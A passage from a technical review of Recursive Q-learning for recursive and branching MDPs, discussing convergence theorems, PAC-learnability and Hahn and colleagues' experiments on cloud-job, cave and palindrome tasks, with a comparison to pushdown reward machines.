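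The theorem doesn't cover truly unlimited depth, however. If infinitely many runs were possible from some starting point, then at each step at least one of the agent's finitely many actions would leave infinitely many runs open. By always choosing such an action, the agent could continue forever, and the model wouldn't be proper. A deterministic proper model therefore has a maximum stack height for each starting point, and one could in principle flatten it into a finite, though perhaps enormous, MDP.

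For multi-exit models with randomness, Hahn and colleagues offer no convergence guarantee. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the learner calculates exit values from estimates that are still changing. Ordinary Q-learning updates the numbers in a fixed set of table rows, but in Recursive Q-learning the estimates at the return ports also determine which rows the learner uses inside the call. If the exit values are (0, 3.02) on one visit and (0, 2.97) on the next, the learner updates different rows. With random noise in every estimate, the same list of exit values might never occur twice, so the learner may not update any one row often enough. Rounding the exit values, as the group did in its experiments, makes rows recur but also introduces errors. The deterministic case avoids this problem because the relevant estimates stop changing after finitely many corrections.

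Undecidability doesn't explain the missing guarantee, because a learner could converge to the right value without ever settling whether that value exceeds a threshold. Nobody would know how large the remaining error was at any given time.

### Estimating a value that no algorithm can compare with a threshold

Theorem 2 states that the optimal value of a multi-exit model is PAC-learnable under extra assumptions. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because estimating a value is easier than deciding which side of a threshold it is on. In the construction with two lanes, a word of 20 or more letters can move the expected reward at most 1/2²² (about 0.00000024) away from 0.5. Checking all the shorter words therefore gives the best achievable value to within that amount. But if none of them exceeds 0.5, a longer word might still exceed it by a smaller margin, and no finite number of checks can rule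 that out.

If the value is above the threshold, an algorithm can still prove it eventually by calculating closer and closer estimates. The algorithm runs forever if the value equals the threshold. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses the same argument for discounted games with partial observation.

Without extra assumptions, no algorithm can even estimate the best success probability in multi-exit models. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that, for any fixed ε between 0 and 0.5, no algorithm can distinguish models where this probability is at least 1 − ε from those where it is at most ε. Their models have no leak, so a very long word can matter as much as a short one. Discounting makes a similar difference for MDPs in which the agent can't fully observe the state. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) explains that algorithms can approximate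 discounted values to any precision, but not the best probability of eventually reaching a target, even with an allowed error of 1/3. Extra structure can help here too. In *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2024) identified a class of models with no observations in which an algorithm can approximate the best long-run average reward.

Theorem 2 has three assumptions:

- Every policy still ends within a uniform expected time after small changes to the probabilities, as in the single-exit PAC theorem.
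- The expected stack height after k steps is at most c₀ − μ(p₁ + … + pₖ), where pᵢ is the probability that the run is still going after i steps. The limit starts at c₀ and falls at a rate set by μ while runs continue.
- The expected total reward of every policy lies between −b and b.

The learner must know c₀, μ and b. It estimates the transition probabilities and cuts off all runs after a fixed number of steps, which leaves a finite MDP. Each pending call can contribute at most about b to the reward after the cut-off, so the learner loses little by ignoring that reward if the expected stack height is small by then.

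Discounting can satisfy all three conditions through the exit lane. With a discount factor λ and a largest one-step reward d, Hahn and colleagues set b = d/(1 − λ), c₀ = 1 + 1/(1 − λ) and μ = 1 − λ. For λ = 0.9 and d = 1, these are 10, 11 and 0.1. To prove the height condition, they add 1/(1 − λ), here 10, to the stack height until the run enters the exit lane. At each step before then, the sum rises by at most 1 with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the run enters the lane and the sum falls by 11. The average change is therefore at most 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. Once in the lane, the run removes one level of the stack at each step.

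Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee an efficient calculation. With λ = 0.9, the learner must follow runs for 66 steps before the remaining reward is sure to be below 0.01. If each component contains two boxes, 66 steps allow up to 33 nested calls and 2³³ (more than 8 billion) different stacks of that height. The proof for undiscounted rewards uses a cut-off of c₀b/(με) steps, where ε is the allowed error. With the same numbers, that is 110,000 steps.

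## Experiments on small test problems

Hahn and colleagues tested both algorithms only on small problems. The 2021 tests compare learned values with exact ones, and the 2022 tests compare Recursive Q-learning with learners that ignore the stack.

### Branching models in Mungojerrie

In 2021, Hahn and colleagues built their algorithm into Mungojerrie, a tool that applies reinforcement learning to models written in a formal language. They ran it on 11 branching MDPs with 3 to 62 types. For each model, a linear-programming solver given all the probabilities computed the lowest expected cost, and Q-learning estimated this cost from samples. The reported estimates are averages of three trials.

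Two of the models are versions of the cloud job. In two others, the agent chooses between two treatments to wipe out a population of bacteria as cheaply as possible. A fifth describes protein synthesis, with active genes, inactive genes and proteins as the entities. A sixth is a variant of the frozen-lake puzzle, in which a walker crosses a grid to reach a target. Here, one of the holes splits the walker in two, and the run ends only when every walker has reached the target. Hahn and colleagues generated the remaining five models at random.

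The results are mixed. For the model cloud1, the estimate was 5.026 and the exact cost 5, so the estimate was about 0.5% too high. For the random model rand3242, it was 4.372 against 4, or 9% too high. The protein estimate was 5.067 against 6, or 16% too low, but 5.067 may be a misprint for 6.067, which would be only 1% off. The exact cost of cloud1 also differs from the 5.8 and 6 hours in the paper's worked example, so the benchmark must use slightly different numbers. For example, three small tasks on the unreliable server would take exactly 5 hours if splitting and merging took no time.

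The learning rate, which stayed at 0.1 by default, is a likely source of error. The convergence theorem requires rates that shrink towards zero, because a fixed rate keeps adding noise. In the worked example, the entry for the interrupt task H would never settle at its true value of 0.25 hours, and its standard deviation would stay at about 0.087, a third of that value. Averaging three independent trials would reduce this only to about 0.05. Taking the minimum of several noisy entries also tends to make the learner's estimates too low.

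The tool treats two actions as equally good if their entries differ by less than 0.01. In the worked example with interruptions, the two servers differ by only 0.0083 hours per task, so the tool would count them as tied even with perfect estimates. Choosing the wrong server would add only 0.025 hours to the whole job.

Hahn and colleagues concluded that the algorithm was ready for practical use without much tuning. That is a strong claim to base on 11 small models, some with errors of 9% or more. They compared estimated costs, not the costs of the learned policies, which could be higher or lower than the estimates. They also didn't run a competing learning method. Others can rerun the tests, because Hahn and colleagues published a virtual machine for the conference's artifact evaluation in April 2021.

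### The cloud job with return values

In the 2022 paper, Hahn and colleagues compared Recursive Q-learning with an ordinary learner that treats calls and returns as normal steps. They used three tasks: the cloud job, a cave and a grid puzzle about palindromes. They trained each method ten times with matching settings and plotted the total reward, using 100 test samples for each measurement.

If the agent always uses the reliable server and never upgrades, each small task is worth −1.4475, so the value of the whole cloud job is

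T = −0.5 + 3 × (−1.4475) − 0.5 = −5.3425

The two halves are the costs of splitting the job and combining the results. With the fast server the total is −6, and running the job undivided gives −8. Over about 50,000 training steps, recursive Q-learning quickly reached the −5.3425 policy, while ordinary Q-learning kept oscillating around a worse one.

The ordinary learner probably oscillates because it uses the same entries for all three small tasks. After the first or second task, another small task follows, and the learner's table has a remaining reward of roughly −4.8. After the third, only the combining step remains, worth −0.5. The entries for S therefore receive targets that differ by about 4.3, while the servers differ by only 0.22. With a fixed learning rate of 0.02, that noise can easily hide which server is better. Recursive Q-learning avoids the problem because its entries for S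 cover only the reward inside S.

The learner rounds each exit value to a multiple of 0.001 as soon as it computes it, so that table rows recur. In this job the rounding should do little harm once the estimates are good. Each pending rerun of H widens the gap between its two exits by up to 0.025, but the gap can't exceed 0.2, because the agent can always upgrade at the next H for 0.2. So only ten different lists of exit values can occur under optimal play, however deep the stack gets. Their gaps differ by at least 0.01, ten times the rounding step. While the estimates are still noisy, the learner can create many more lists.

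No theorem guarantees convergence here, because the job is random and H has two exits. The test is therefore evidence that the algorithm can work beyond its guarantees, but the case is easy. The optimal policy upgrades when eight reruns are pending, yet a policy that ignores the stack does only 0.000015 worse. The average of 100 runs has a random error of about 0.014, roughly a thousand times that difference, so the curves can't show whether the learner ever found the upgrade rule.

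### An endless cave

In the second task, an agent has fallen into an infinitely deep cave without climbing gear. The levels alternate between two layouts, only one of which contains the gear, at a known place. The agent can walk in four directions or go down a level. Some cells hold traps. With probability 0.5, a trap moves the agent to a random position and drops it to the next level. Once the agent has the gear, traps no longer affect it and it can climb, but only from the place where it fell. The agent aims to get out as soon as possible, with a penalty of 1 for each step.

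Going down is a call and climbing up is a return. The agent always returns with the gear, so the return carries no information and one exit per level is enough. The agent can cross the traps to reach the gear quickly, at the risk of falling many more levels, or avoid them. At a trap probability of 0.5, crossing is better. Recursive Q-learning converged to that strategy over about 200,000 steps, while ordinary Q-learning's policy did not improve.

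In a single-exit model, some optimal policy ignores the stack, so the ordinary learner's table can represent the right policy. But the learner has trouble estimating values, because an agent ten levels down updates the same entry as an agent two levels down when both are in the same cell of the same layout, even though the deeper agent has many more levels to return from. The recursive version stores the reward up to the end of the current level and adds the rest separately.

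This task comes closest to being covered by a convergence theorem, but Hahn and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.2, and Theorem 6 requires one that shrinks. They also don't show that the cave is proper. At each step the agent has a 0.01 chance of going up a level with the gear, but this kind of discounting ends only the current component, so it doesn't make every single-exit model proper.

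Whether Theorem 6 applies here depends on whether an agent with the gear can still go down, which the task description doesn't say. If it can't, the first lucky return comes after at most 100 steps on average. The agent then has at most about 100 levels to climb, and the same 0.01 chance limits the average time on each to 100 steps. Even a very bad policy would therefore finish within about 10,000 steps on average. If the agent can go down again after each return, a policy that always does so makes an average of 99 calls per level. Each of those calls leads to 99 more on average, so the expected length of the run is infinite and Theorem 6 doesn't apply.

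### Palindromes and the neural version

The third task uses a 3 × 3 grid with the goal in the centre. The agent must reach the goal with a sequence of moves that forms an even-length palindrome. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is but still adds a move to the sequence. A special action marks the middle of the sequence, and using it again declares the end. The reward is 50 for success, −5 for a move that breaks the palindrome, and −1 for every other step.

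An agent that starts in the top middle cell can solve the task by moving south, north, north, south. It enters the centre, returns to the top, bumps into the wall and enters the centre again. Going south once reaches the goal but isn't a palindrome of even length, and going south twice overshoots. The agent marks the middle after the first two moves, so the run has five steps at −1 before the final 50, for a total of 45. From a corner, the agent must solve the same problem in both directions, so it needs at least eight moves and the best total is 41.

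A machine with a stack can check the sequence by pushing each move in the first half and removing one for each matching move in the second half. In the recursive MDP, a push is a call and a removal is a return. Finite memory isn't enough, since the first half can have any length. With probability 0.01 per step, the environment replaces the agent's choice with the special action, so that no policy can go on forever.

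Hahn and colleagues used a neural network instead of a table for this task. They based it on DQN (deep Q-network), a method in which a network learns to predict action values. The network takes the position and the unrounded exit values as input, and similar exit values can lead to similar predictions. It has two hidden layers of 128 units each.

DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, here 256 at a time out of up to 20,000. A second copy of the network, updated every 500 steps, supplies the predictions used in the targets, so the targets don't change with every small adjustment. The recursive version also has to store each step's exit values and the number the target needs when a call starts or ends. The network calculates these numbers when the agent takes the step and doesn't recalculate them, so training can use exit values that are thousands of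 steps out of date, a complication that ordinary DQN doesn't have.

Over about 300,000 training steps, the recursive version converged to an optimal strategy, while ordinary DQN didn't find a good one. None of the convergence theorems cover neural networks. The task is also random and multi-exit, so even the tabular algorithm would have no convergence guarantee.

Unlike the other two tasks, this one requires memory. In the four-move solution above, the agent starts in the top middle cell, where it must go south, and is there again two moves later, when it must mark the middle. An agent that sees only its cell and whether it has marked the middle can't tell these moments apart. Ordinary DQN gets no information about the pending calls, so its failure is unsurprising. Testing a learner that saw the top few items on the stack, or one whose network had its own memory, would be more informative,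 but Hahn and colleagues tested neither.

### Rewards that depend on a stack

The palindrome task is an example of a context-free reward machine. An ordinary reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks the events in a run and assigns rewards, so it can reward "fetch the key, then open the door" even if the environment doesn't record who has the key. A context-free reward machine adds a stack. Hahn and colleagues say that recursive MDPs can express any such requirement on a finite environment.

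Varricchione and colleagues (2025) compared agents that see a pushdown reward machine's whole stack with agents that see only its top k symbols, a comparison the palindrome test lacks. One task is to find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. The stack stores the outward path, and the agent needs only the top symbol to choose the next step back. Both kinds of agent learned the task in a 5 × 5 maze, but only the agent that saw just the top symbol learned it in 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes.

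The size of the table explains this well. With four directions there are about 1.1 trillion possible stacks of height 20, and a learner that sees the whole stack must treat each one as a different situation, while a learner that sees one symbol has only five cases, including the empty stack. The treasure marks the middle of the sequence, which makes this task simpler than the palindrome puzzle. Pushdown reward machines are deterministic, so they can't guess an unmarked middle, whereas Hahn and colleagues let the agent mark it.

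The comparison also included Bester and colleagues' counting reward automata, which use counters in place of a stack. With two or more counters, they can express anything a computer program can check, but the counts may become very large. For example, an automaton can remember a path by storing it as a base-4 number, which can grow fourfold with every step. On the treasure task, one agent trained this way succeeded only in the smallest maze and another in none. In a task that needs only counting, the agent visits a cell until its label changes and then visits another cell the same number of times. A counter-based agent did about as well on this task as the agent that saw the top stack symbol, though its results varied more.

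Varricchione and colleagues also tested a learner with its own memory. In a continuous world, the agent touches eight numbered balls and then has to recall, in reverse order, whether each number was odd or even. An agent that saw the top of the stack performed the task consistently on both maps. A second agent used a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. It improved on the smaller map but never matched the first agent, and it failed on the larger map. The recurrent agent had no access to the reward machine, so it had to discover the structure of the task as well as remember the balls.

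Hiding the lower part of the stack can also hurt performance. In a cleaning task, the stack holds one to five symbols, one for each paint stain, and the agent does best by requesting exactly that many units of soap. Five agents were tested, the first able to see one symbol and the fifth able to see all five. Results improved with each additional visible symbol, and only the fifth agent was optimal.

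Varricchione and colleagues didn't run Recursive Q-learning on any of these tasks, so the results don't compare exit values with the top of the stack. They note that Hahn and colleagues give no formal argument for the connection to context-free reward machines, and they leave that argument to future research.
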